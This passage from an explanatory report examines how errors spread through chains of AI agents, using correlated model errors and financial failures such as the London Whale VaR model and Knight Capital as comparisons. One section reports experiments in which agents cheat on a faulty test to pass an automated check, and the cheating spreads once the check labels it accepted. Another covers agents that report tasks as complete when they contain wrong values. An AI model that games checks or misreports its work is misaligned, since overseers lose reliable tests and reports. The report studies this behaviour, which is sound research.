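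A stronger model is better at noticing errors when it can check its input against another source. When Jia and colleagues planted invented facts in MetaGPT, the robustness score was 45% with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 compared its input with the original task in the shared record. In Camel, which has no such record, the stronger model offered little advantage.

Stronger models also follow instructions more faithfully, which is harmful when the instructions are wrong. When told to trust every answer, DeepSeek-V3 often checked anyway, so Table-Critic scored 71% with it, compared with 6% with the stronger GPT-5. The rewritten instructions used by Huang and colleagues also did more harm with the stronger model. They reduced performance by 11.4% with GPT-3.5 and 18.2% with GPT-4o, because the more capable faulty agent was better at hiding its errors. When a program inserted the errors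 instead, performance fell about equally with both models.

A better model can also make a team unnecessary. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks, and this was their most robust result. The effect of using a team still varied among newer models. On a set of web research tasks, independent workers running on GPT-5.2 had a success rate of 35%, compared with 45% for a single agent. With Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 40% for independent workers and 36% for a single agent.

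The most recent comparison suggests that the arrangement of agents matters more than the choice of model when messages go missing or arrive damaged. Zhou and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models, which are recent but not the strongest available. Switching between these models rescued 0.2% to 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to the team with the extra route rescued 19.3% to 27.0%. The two changes rescued largely different runs. Better reasoning sometimes helped an agent use its evidence better, but it could not make up for a missing report.

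## When many models depend on the same wrong source

An extra route to a decision helps only if it brings different information. If the credit model and the terms agent in the lending chain both look up the applicant's income in the same wrong file, their figures agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Components that share a weakness can also make the same mistake even when each receives correct data. Bank guidance treats both kinds of dependence as part of aggregate model risk.

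### One wrong input for many agents

Yu and colleagues, who developed the REPA method for predicting how errors spread, also measured how much harm a shared wrong input does. A language model made a small, fluent change to the text that accompanied a question, such as a different name, date or quantity. In the shared-source version, every agent that read the common input received the altered text, while in the single-point version one agent received it and the others kept the original. A separate judge then compared the final answers with reference answers.

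The researchers used three Qwen models in six arrangements: a line, parallel workers who vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a full mesh. Averaged over the six arrangements, the shared-source error lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while the single-point error lowered it by about 2 to 4. The shared-source error did more harm in every combination of model and arrangement, including those with voting.

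The most likely reason is that the agents in the single-point version still had a correct copy among them, so one agent could contradict another. The two versions also differ in how many agents read the altered text, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between arrangements, which the averages don't show. With Qwen2.5-14B, the shared-source error reduced the full mesh's accuracy from 38% to 8%, but the feedback loop's only from 34% to 28%. The largest model, Qwen3.5-122B, was the most accurate in every arrangement when nothing was altered, but the error still reduced its accuracy by 21 to 33 percentage points.

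These results come from factual questions, one family of models and fixed workflows. Agents that can search for a second source might recover more often. Using models from different companies would not help with this kind of error, because they will all report $105,000 if that is what the file contains. It might help when agents built on similar models share weaknesses and fail on the same inputs, which Reid and colleagues call "monoculture collapse".

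### The arithmetic of a shared blind spot

Suppose five checkers examine the same work, and an error escapes only if all five miss it. If each checker misses 10% of errors independently, all five miss about one error in 100,000 (0.1<sup>5</sup>). Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's misses are errors that none of the five can detect. These make up 1% of all errors, so about one error in 100 gets past every checker.

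Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives a formula for this situation. If *b* is the share of errors that everyone misses, *a* is each checker's chance of missing any other error, and *m* is the number of checkers, the share that escapes is

*b* + (1 − *b*)*a*<sup>*m*</sup>

Here *b* is 1%, and *a* has to be about 9.1% for each checker to miss 10% in total.

| Checkers | Errors that escape if misses are independent | Errors that escape with a 1% shared blind spot |
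|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0006% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0000% |

The second checker is well worth having, but the fourth adds almost nothing. The only way to get below 1% is to shrink the set of errors that every checker misses, for instance by adding a checker that uses different evidence.

Developers can easily overlook a blind spot like this in the statistics they usually collect. In this example, the correlation between any two checkers' misses is only 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always miss the same errors. Chen also shows that correlations between pairs can't determine how often three or more models all fail. Two groups of models can have identical correlations and different blind spots, so a developer has to count the joint failures directly.

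### Programmers who never spoke to each other

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and putting the outputs to a vote. N-version programming, as the method is called, relies on the teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students received the same specification and strict instructions not to discuss the work.

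Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed together. Knight and Leveson had suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working alone make mistakes in the same places. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar.

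In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting attempts passed the first 200 tests. On a million further tests, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and in 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these programs, both failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of those 121 pairs came from different coding tools. The task called for the smallest circle that contains three points, and the most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

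Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. But more than half of the single-program failures came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and two better programs can easily outvote it. Voting did much less about the shared mistake. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each, and the worst trios failed 419 times when voting. If those 18 programs all fail on the same 419 inputs, any trio with at least two of them will get those inputs wrong. That is true of 31% of trios, which would give an average of about 131 failures, matching the measured average.

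### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Random choice understates how much agreement to expect even from unrelated models, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But models drawn to the same wrong option still share a weakness, and the reason they agree on a falsehood makes little difference to a chain of agents.

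When models were wrong, the more accurate ones agreed with each other more often, even after the researchers controlled for shared developers. When the same study used models to judge other models' answers, the judges tended to overrate weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. A reviewer agent in a chain is likely to have the same problem.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what such agreement costs a panel. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the panel is worth about

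*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent judges. The measured correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2. However many similar judges joined the panel, it could never be worth more than 1/0.391, or 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of the answers counted as wrong may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the shared errors. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent ones.

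Chen compared 67 models from 21 providers, including newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On a set of mathematics problems, every model failed the same 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2%. The rate estimated from correlations between pairs of models was only 2.1%. The 5.2% may be too high. The best model scored just 83.6% on a benchmark that Chen elsewhere describes as saturated, so the automatic grader may have rejected some correct answers from every model.

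Chen's test of question formats does not depend on that grader. At least one of 52 models answered each multiple-choice science question correctly. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions and had a panel of five models grade the replies, every model failed on 10 of them. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model usually picks the right answer, if only by luck. Agents in a chain mostly write free text, so multiple-choice tests probably underestimate the errors they share.

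### How much mixing providers helps

Models from the same developer make slightly more similar mistakes than models from different developers. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different ones. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven developers reduced the panel's effective size from 2.2 independent judges to 1.9.

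Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a real drop in correlation may achieve little. If two checkers accept false claims at rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ*√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

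Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both checkers accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one checker with one that accepts only 10% of false claims reduces it to 6.3%.

The correlations in this example come from Gorbett and colleagues, who measured them within and across families of models, using 15 models with downloadable weights. They used simple classifiers that labeled each claim true or false based on a model's internal numbers. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models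 came from different families.

Mixing models works better when they are similarly accurate. On difficult questions, Chen compared three answers from the best single model with one answer each from three different models of similar accuracy. The mixed group scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average. When Chen formed groups without matching their accuracy, a majority vote scored about 10 points lower than the group's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

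Song (2026) reports the most favourable result for adding a different model in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review and one by a different company's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the other company's model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so that model may just have been a better reviewer. The evidence is also weak because Song excluded one set of same-model reviews whose origin was doubtful and could not verify the rest.

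Adding a second provider is therefore a modest improvement at best, and an organisation should test the specific pair of models on its own work before relying on it. None of these studies supports multiplying the two error rates as if the models erred independently.

### How mortgage securities failed together

Chen compares the gap between pairwise correlations and joint failures to a known problem with collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). To create a CDO, a bank pools many debts (before 2008, often securities backed by home loans) and sells claims on the pool in slices called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs the first losses, and the top tranche loses money only if a large part of the pool fails. The top tranche's rating therefore depends heavily on default correlation, the tendency of debts to fail together.

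In a simplified pool of 100 securities, each has a 5% chance of default, and the top tranche loses money if more than 20 default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is about one in 50 million. If instead there is a one-in-50 chance of a national housing slump, which raises each security's chance of default from 4% to 54%, the average chance is still 5% and the correlation between any two securities is only 0.10. But a slump will almost certainly cause more than 20 defaults, so the top tranche now has a one-in-50 chance of losing money, about a million times the chance when defaults are independent.

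Something similar happened in the United States, where bankers expected good loans in one region to make up for losses in another. According to the final report of the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, borrowers instead defaulted in large numbers across the country, and the mortgage-backed securities "turned out to be highly correlated." *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) names overreliance on statistical models that ignored economy-wide default correlation as one of the main causes of the ratings disaster. CDOs also had very uniform structures, so one omission could affect many of them.

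Actual risk could be far higher than models predicted. In March 2007 the rating agency Moody's gave its top rating to some constant proportion debt obligations, the type of investment behind the Rembrandt notes described earlier. That rating required a modelled chance of default within a year of less than one in 250,000, but the notes defaulted. Investors closed out most other notes of this type at a loss, and later calculations suggest that most or all of any remaining notes would have defaulted by late November 2008. These notes depended on the price of default insurance as well as on defaults, so they don't show how often ordinary CDOs failed.

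Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that S&P and Moody's disagreed considerably about default correlations and even about the quality of the debts in the pool, so a single copied correlation figure does not fully explain their errors. Yet the two agencies typically gave their top rating to tranches of identical size. When a competitor's assumptions were more lenient, an agency would raise its rating above what its own model supported. One agency's rating therefore partly depended on the other's, although the two appeared independent.

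The evidence on whether a second rating helped is mixed. More than 80% of the tranches in *Credit Rating Crisis* had ratings from two or three agencies, and those with only one were more likely to be downgraded later. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that top-rated tranches with ratings from both S&P and Moody's defaulted more often than those with only one of the two. Both findings may be correct, because downgrades and defaults are different outcomes and the second finding covers only top-rated tranches. Neither finding supports treating two matching ratings as strong confirmation.

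Poor data and incentives also contributed. A US Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, lists inaccurate models alongside the agencies' drive for market share, pressure from investment banks and too few resources to monitor ratings. The subcommittee also found the agencies had little data on how high-risk mortgages perform, especially when house prices stagnate or fall. A model fitted to years of rising prices would have underestimated losses even if its correlation formula had been sound.

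Griffin and Tang, in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, provide the clearest evidence that the models were only part of the problem. They examined 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 and found that the outputs of a rating agency's model were more accurate than the ratings the agency actually gave. People had therefore made the ratings worse by adjusting the model's outputs. Those outputs could still have been much too optimistic, even though they were better than the final ratings.

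Other firms used the published ratings in their own decisions. US regulations allowed certain financial institutions to buy only securities rated investment grade. An investor or bank that used a rating in its own risk model took on the agency's assumptions without seeing them. Holding many different CDOs gave little protection, because the same fall in house prices could damage all of them. The FCIC names Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, which had arranged many CDOs, and the insurers AIG, Ambac and MBIA among the firms with the greatest losses.

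## When a wrong output changes later decisions

A decision based on an error can change the inputs to the chain's later decisions, for example by raising a limit, giving employees a reason to act differently or moving a market price. Engineers call this feedback, and it can keep an error going long after someone has corrected the original mistake.

The limits agent in the lending chain creates feedback, because the misread income also raises the limit for similar borrowers. The bank may read the next applicant's form correctly and still offer too much, and that loan becomes part of the data for the next limit update.

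Gains still multiply along a path, with each round of lending as another step. Suppose the misread form makes the limit $1,000 too high. If each update carries forward half of the previous excess, the excess falls to $500, then $250, and is about $31 after five rounds. If each update carries forward 110%, the excess grows to about $2,594 after ten rounds. Correcting the form at that point would not remove the excess, because it now comes from the later loans.

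### Why a trading office wanted a new risk model

In 2012 the US bank JPMorgan Chase lost $6.2 billion in its Chief Investment Office (CIO), which had adopted a faulty risk model early that year. The CIO mainly invested customers' deposits that the bank had not lent out. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014) describes a $350 billion portfolio of mostly high-quality bonds. A small team in London also traded credit default swaps, which work like insurance against companies failing to repay their debts. The team's holdings, called the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, were officially meant to offset some of the bank's losses if its borrowers defaulted.

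In December 2011, senior management told the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier holdings count for more. Regulators use this total to decide how much capital a bank needs to absorb losses. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired a Senate inquiry into the losses, described what followed in a letter to regulators, *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013). The traders estimated that selling enough of the portfolio would cost $400 million to $516 million. Ina Drew, the head of the CIO, asked whether they could avoid a "fire sale", and the office decided to add new positions meant to offset the old ones.

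A target meant to reduce risk gave the traders a reason to take more. They bought insurance on riskier companies and sold it on safer ones. The portfolio began losing money in January. According to the exhibit list in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), an internal email that month warned that attempts to control the losses were only making the portfolio bigger.

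The new positions also increased the portfolio's value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most it should lose over a set period at a given confidence level. For example, if a one-day VaR at 95% confidence is $100 million, losses should exceed $100 million on only about one trading day in 20. According to Zeissler and colleagues, the CIO exceeded its VaR limit on four consecutive days in January and also pushed the whole bank over its limit. The CIO could have sold some positions to reduce its VaR, but it was already developing a new VaR model that gave lower figures.

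The emails show that staff wanted the model partly for this reason. In one, the writer refers to "Pat's model" and hopes for quick approval. Pat is apparently Patrick Hagan, a quantitative analyst whom The Nation's *A Failed Whale, and How to Fix It* mentions in its account of the inquiry. In another, the writer recommends keeping up the pressure on the bank's model validators. In a third, from late January, the writer estimates that the new method would lower the CIO's reported VaR from more than $115 million to about $76 million, and concludes that "limit issues should therefore cease".

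Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)* quotes the Senate report's description of the model. The man who developed it at the portfolio manager's request also operated it. The model had flawed and untested components, and someone had to upload key trading data by hand every day. Staff pasted data from one spreadsheet to another, so each calculation depended on a series of manual steps.

The bank nevertheless approved the model, and the CIO began using it on 30 January. Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going* reports that approval went up to the chief executive, Jamie Dimon. Demos, an advocacy group, objected that a bank should run a new model alongside the old one for several months to look for anomalies. SR 11-7 had been in force since the previous year, so the approval also raises questions about how well that guidance worked.

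### A sum in place of an average

The spreadsheet that calculated VaR contained a wrong formula, as Treasury & Risk (2013) reported from the bank's own investigation. Forensic Legibility reports that the bank's task force found the formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved the volatility that went into the model.

Suppose the formula measures the change in a rate that rises from 2% to 3%. The change is 1 percentage point, the average of the two rates is 2.5%, and their sum is 5%.

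| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Change divided by the average: 1 / 2.5 | 40% |
| Change divided by the sum: 1 / 5 | 20% |

Dividing by the sum of the two rates instead of their average halved every change, because the sum is always twice the average. The results still rose and fell on the right days and never looked impossible. Comparing them with a separate calculation would have exposed the mistake, but anyone who checked only whether VaR responded to market movements would have found nothing odd.

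An error in calculating value at risk (VaR) matters because the bank uses VaR to limit how much a trader can hold. Suppose the limit is $100 million, and every $1 billion of a certain position adds $2 million to VaR. A trader can then hold $50 billion. If a faulty formula reduces the addition to $1 million, the trader can hold $100 billion, and the true VaR of that position is $200 million, twice the limit.

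The CIO's reported VaR immediately fell by about half, according to Zeissler and colleagues. The formula error may not explain the whole fall, because the new model also used a different method and had other operational errors. The fall predicted in the January email was only about a third. The formula error alone could have halved the VaR only if it affected nearly all the volatility in the calculation.

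The bank later returned to the old model. InvestmentNews' *Hardy har VAR* compares the two models' results for the first quarter of 2012. In April JPMorgan reported an average VaR of $67 million for the CIO, and in May it revised this to $129 million, so investors had seen a figure 48% below the revised one.

### How much of the loss the model caused

The portfolio's net size rose from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012. By then the CIO had internally reported a loss of $719 million for the quarter. The traders had been valuing their positions too favourably, and correcting this later added $660 million. The total loss reached $6.2 billion by December, so more than three-quarters of it came after March, even though Drew had stopped the trading strategy on March 23. Other investors knew roughly what JPMorgan held and traded against it while it tried to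 sell.

The new model most plausibly contributed by making these positions easier to build. It removed one obstacle at the end of January, just before most of the growth. Demos argues that the traders used the extra room to add risk. A news report reposted by Better Markets goes further, saying that adopting a formula that understated risk "fueled" the loss.

However, the bank might not have acted on a correct VaR either, since it did little about the other warnings it had. Mother Jones counts 330 breaches of risk rules in the first four months of 2012. The Senate report, as quoted by Common Dreams (2013), found that breaches were "largely ignored or ended by raising the relevant risk limit".

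One ignored warning came from a separate model, the Comprehensive Risk Measure, which estimates with 99% confidence how much a portfolio could lose in a year under severe stress. At the end of February its estimate was $6.3 billion, having more than quadrupled in less than seven weeks. A senior CIO risk manager dismissed the result as "garbage". The head of the team that developed the model replied that the increase was real and came from $33 billion of new positions.

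This figure is an estimate at 99% confidence, so it describes an extreme outcome, not the expected loss. Levin's letter overstates what one case can show when it treats the figure as an accurate prediction because the final loss was $6.2 billion. But the sudden increase was a good reason to stop and investigate, and Levin is probably right that acting on it would have prevented the very large trades of late March.

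Another limit, based on a simpler measure, did work. It capped the expected change in the portfolio's value if the price of default insurance rose by 10% on every position. The portfolio exceeded this limit on 22 March, and Drew halted trading the next day, after learning of the breach. This suggests that an accurate VaR could have stopped the growth earlier if management had taken it as seriously.

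The traders' valuations also fed back into later decisions. Credit default swaps have one price for buyers and another for sellers, and many firms value them at the midpoint. The traders used whichever end of the range made their losses look smaller, hoping that the market would recover before they had to report the rest. Two internal reviews raised no objection. The figures managers had when deciding whether to continue the strategy therefore understated both its risk and its losses.

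Opinions at the time differed on how much VaR was to blame. *JP Morgan's 'London whale' losses spark VAR debate* reported that some experts considered it blameless and others considered it partly responsible. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) called the Chief Investment Office's "judgment, execution and escalation" poor. According to the Los Angeles Times (2013), Senate investigators mainly blamed risky bets that executives failed to catch despite many warning signs.

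The evidence favours the investigators' view. The strategy lost the money, the traders' valuations concealed part of the loss, and managers ignored several measures that worked. The faulty model probably increased the loss by allowing larger positions, but nobody can say by how much without knowing what managers would have done with the correct figures.

### Four million trades in 45 minutes

Feedback can also prevent harm, for instance when a machine stops buying once an order is complete. The broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because this kind of feedback was missing. The fault was in software deployment, not in a statistical model. The US market regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), describes the failure.

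Knight handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router received customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

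In late July 2012 a Knight technician installed new code on only seven of the router's eight servers, and no second person checked the installation. The new code reused the flag, or software switch, that had previously activated Power Peg. When the first orders with this flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers processed them correctly and the eighth started Power Peg.

Without its counter, the eighth server kept sending orders. Knight's customers had placed 212 orders, and the router turned them into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this to the router.

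Knight's staff then made the problem worse. They wrongly suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, so incoming orders activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight also missed earlier warning signs. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, well before the market opened at 9:30, its system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and contained the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to the router, so it could not stop a trade even when the measurement was right. JPMorgan's VaR limit, by contrast, failed because it relied on a wrong measurement.

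The trades also changed the market for other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Some investors received better prices than they otherwise would have, and others received worse ones.

Knight had a chance to look for this kind of weakness after a smaller incident in October 2011. After a weekend test, one of its trading desks kept using the test data for real quotes on Monday morning, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added the test data to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. It later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

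### Agents that read their own mistakes

An agent reads a record of its own earlier steps before taking the next one. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, mistakes in that record made new mistakes more likely, an effect they call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after many wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely.

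Even very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 became less accurate as the researchers added mistakes. Removing older steps from the record helped. Asking models to recheck their earlier answers had mixed results, partly because the checks used up the available space and introduced new arithmetic errors. The Qwen3 models that reason in writing were unaffected, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

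To see whether self-conditioning also occurs in more realistic tasks, the researchers read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because the researchers had to decide from each description whether an earlier mistake had led to the later ones.

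*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled test in ALFWorld, where an agent carries out household tasks through text commands. In ordinary runs, the model Qwen3-8B succeeded 40.1% of the time when its record contained no failed actions, and 6.7% of the time when failed actions and error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Much of this gap could exist because harder tasks cause more failures.

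The researchers therefore paused runs partway through and added failed actions to the record, without changing the simulated house or the number of steps left. One added failure lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Adding neutral text of the same length also lowered the rate. Subtracting that effect leaves 1.9 to 3.8 points due to the failures themselves, far less than the gap in ordinary runs.

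An earlier mistake can also persist without making the agent worse at its task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on processing a list of records and numbering each one. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's past answers by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still 10 too high at least 16 steps later, although each new step was correct by itself. When a reminder of the correct number came before every message, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps.

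Other experiments show that agents can benefit from a record of their mistakes. *LEAF* (2026) tested language models that control robots and have to discover why a task went wrong. After a failed first attempt, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 86% of the time when it kept the history of earlier attempts and 62% of the time when it started each retry without one. For Claude Opus 5.5, the rates were 79% and 58%. Weaker models gained only 11 to 13 percentage points from keeping the history.

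*When to Intervene?* (2026) examined runs in which an agent had already recovered from one error. Those agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, since an agent may recover from two similar errors simply because it handles that type well.

These results seem less contradictory given what the agent can learn from each record. The wrong totals that Sinha and colleagues added carried no label, so the models could easily treat them as correct. The failed household actions came with error messages, but the actions changed nothing and gave the agent little information about how to finish its task. A robot's failed attempt, by contrast, contains clues about the hidden cause. The robot experiments also used much stronger models, which may explain part of the difference. Small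 models sometimes can't use even an obvious warning, and *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes some that repeat a command they have just seen fail.

Deleting a mistake from an agent's record can do harm, especially if the mistake's effects remain. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused 319 runs after an agent had entered a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan, then let another model continue. In one version, they added a note that explained the mistake and gave the correct value. In another, they rewrote the record to show the agent entering the correct value, but left the wrong one in the plan.

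The new model got 66% of the remaining entries right with the truthful note, compared with 51% with a note that contained no useful information. With the falsified record, it got 44% right, compared with 50% with the original record, even though the falsified record contained the same correct value as the truthful note. A model is unlikely to repeat a job that it treats as finished. The truthful note and the falsified record also differed in who appeared to provide the value and where it appeared, so truthfulness may not explain the whole difference.

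False reports of success also arise without any interference. The researchers examined 1,074 runs in which an agent had declared its task complete. In 393, the plan contained a wrong value that the software had confirmed as successfully entered. The confirmation meant only that the software had saved the value, but it could easily lead the agent to treat the value as correct.

### When a check accepts a teammate's cheat

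In a team, one agent's output can change how other agents behave. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments and 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The agents knew the rule and broke it, so the experiments concern conduct rather than factual error, but they are relevant to error propagation because a wrong verdict from a check influenced what later agents did.

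Each agent received a programming task with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. Agents were instructed not to write code specially for the tests, and to report the problem if they could not complete the task. An agent could obey and fail the test, or cheat by making its program return the wrong answer needed to pass. The software automatically labelled code "accepted" if it passed.

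When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, but in teams 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any of their teammates' work. A follow-up experiment traced this difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which told agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In that experiment, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when their instructions included the sentence, and 4 of 68 team members cheated when theirs did not.

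Agents then read a shared record of their teammates' code. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. Vaid also planted different numbers of accepted cheats in the record and measured how three models responded.

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
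| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The results therefore depend heavily on the model, and most of the experiments used only gpt-5.6-luna.

Agents copied the same code much more often when the record labelled it "accepted" than when it was labelled "rejected" or had no label. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Agents appear to have treated the label partly as permission, and some cited the earlier acceptance in their written reasoning.

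But many agents also copied rejected cheats. An AI reviewer checked the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it. A likely reason is that the record also showed them how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. A reviewer that catches an error but leaves it where other agents can read it may therefore stop only part of the spread.

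Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Agents did not always keep cheating on later problems, and whether they did seems to have depended mostly on what they could still read. In one experiment, agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, and 70% cheated again. Among agents whose first record had been empty, 32% cheated. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents who went on to a second problem followed the rule.

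Honest agents could slow the spread by posting a warning in the team's chat that named the faulty test and repeated the rule. In the networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds with these warnings, compared with 30% without them. The effect of a warning depended on whether the automated check had already accepted the cheat in the record. After reading a warning, 82% of agents cheated if the check had accepted it, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

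## Finding and stopping an error inside the chain

A wrong value does less harm if someone finds it early, tells the people who can act on it, and corrects both the value and everything that depended on it. An organisation can do one of these jobs well and still fail at the next. At AXA Rosenberg, a California investment manager, clients learned of an error three years after it began.

### A missing conversion at AXA Rosenberg

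The firm chose shares largely by computer. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), its Alpha Model evaluated companies, its Risk Model estimated the risks of holding their shares, and its Optimizer balanced the two and recommended a portfolio. The risks included those specific to one company and common factor risks, such as a slump in the oil industry, which affect many shares at once.

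In April 2007 the firm introduced a new Risk Model. Parts of it sent figures to the Optimizer as decimals and other parts sent percentages, so the Optimizer had to convert the decimals. Two programmers wrote the code that linked the components, but it did not make the conversion. A risk of 5% might arrive as 0.05 and count for a hundredth of what it should. The mistake effectively removed common factor risks from the calculation. Nobody independent checked the programmers' work, and the firm's simulations did not expose the error.

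Clients complained that their portfolios were performing poorly and held too much in certain industries, as one would expect if the Optimizer ignored industry risks. The cause emerged only in June 2009, when an employee testing another new Risk Model compared its results with those of the existing one.

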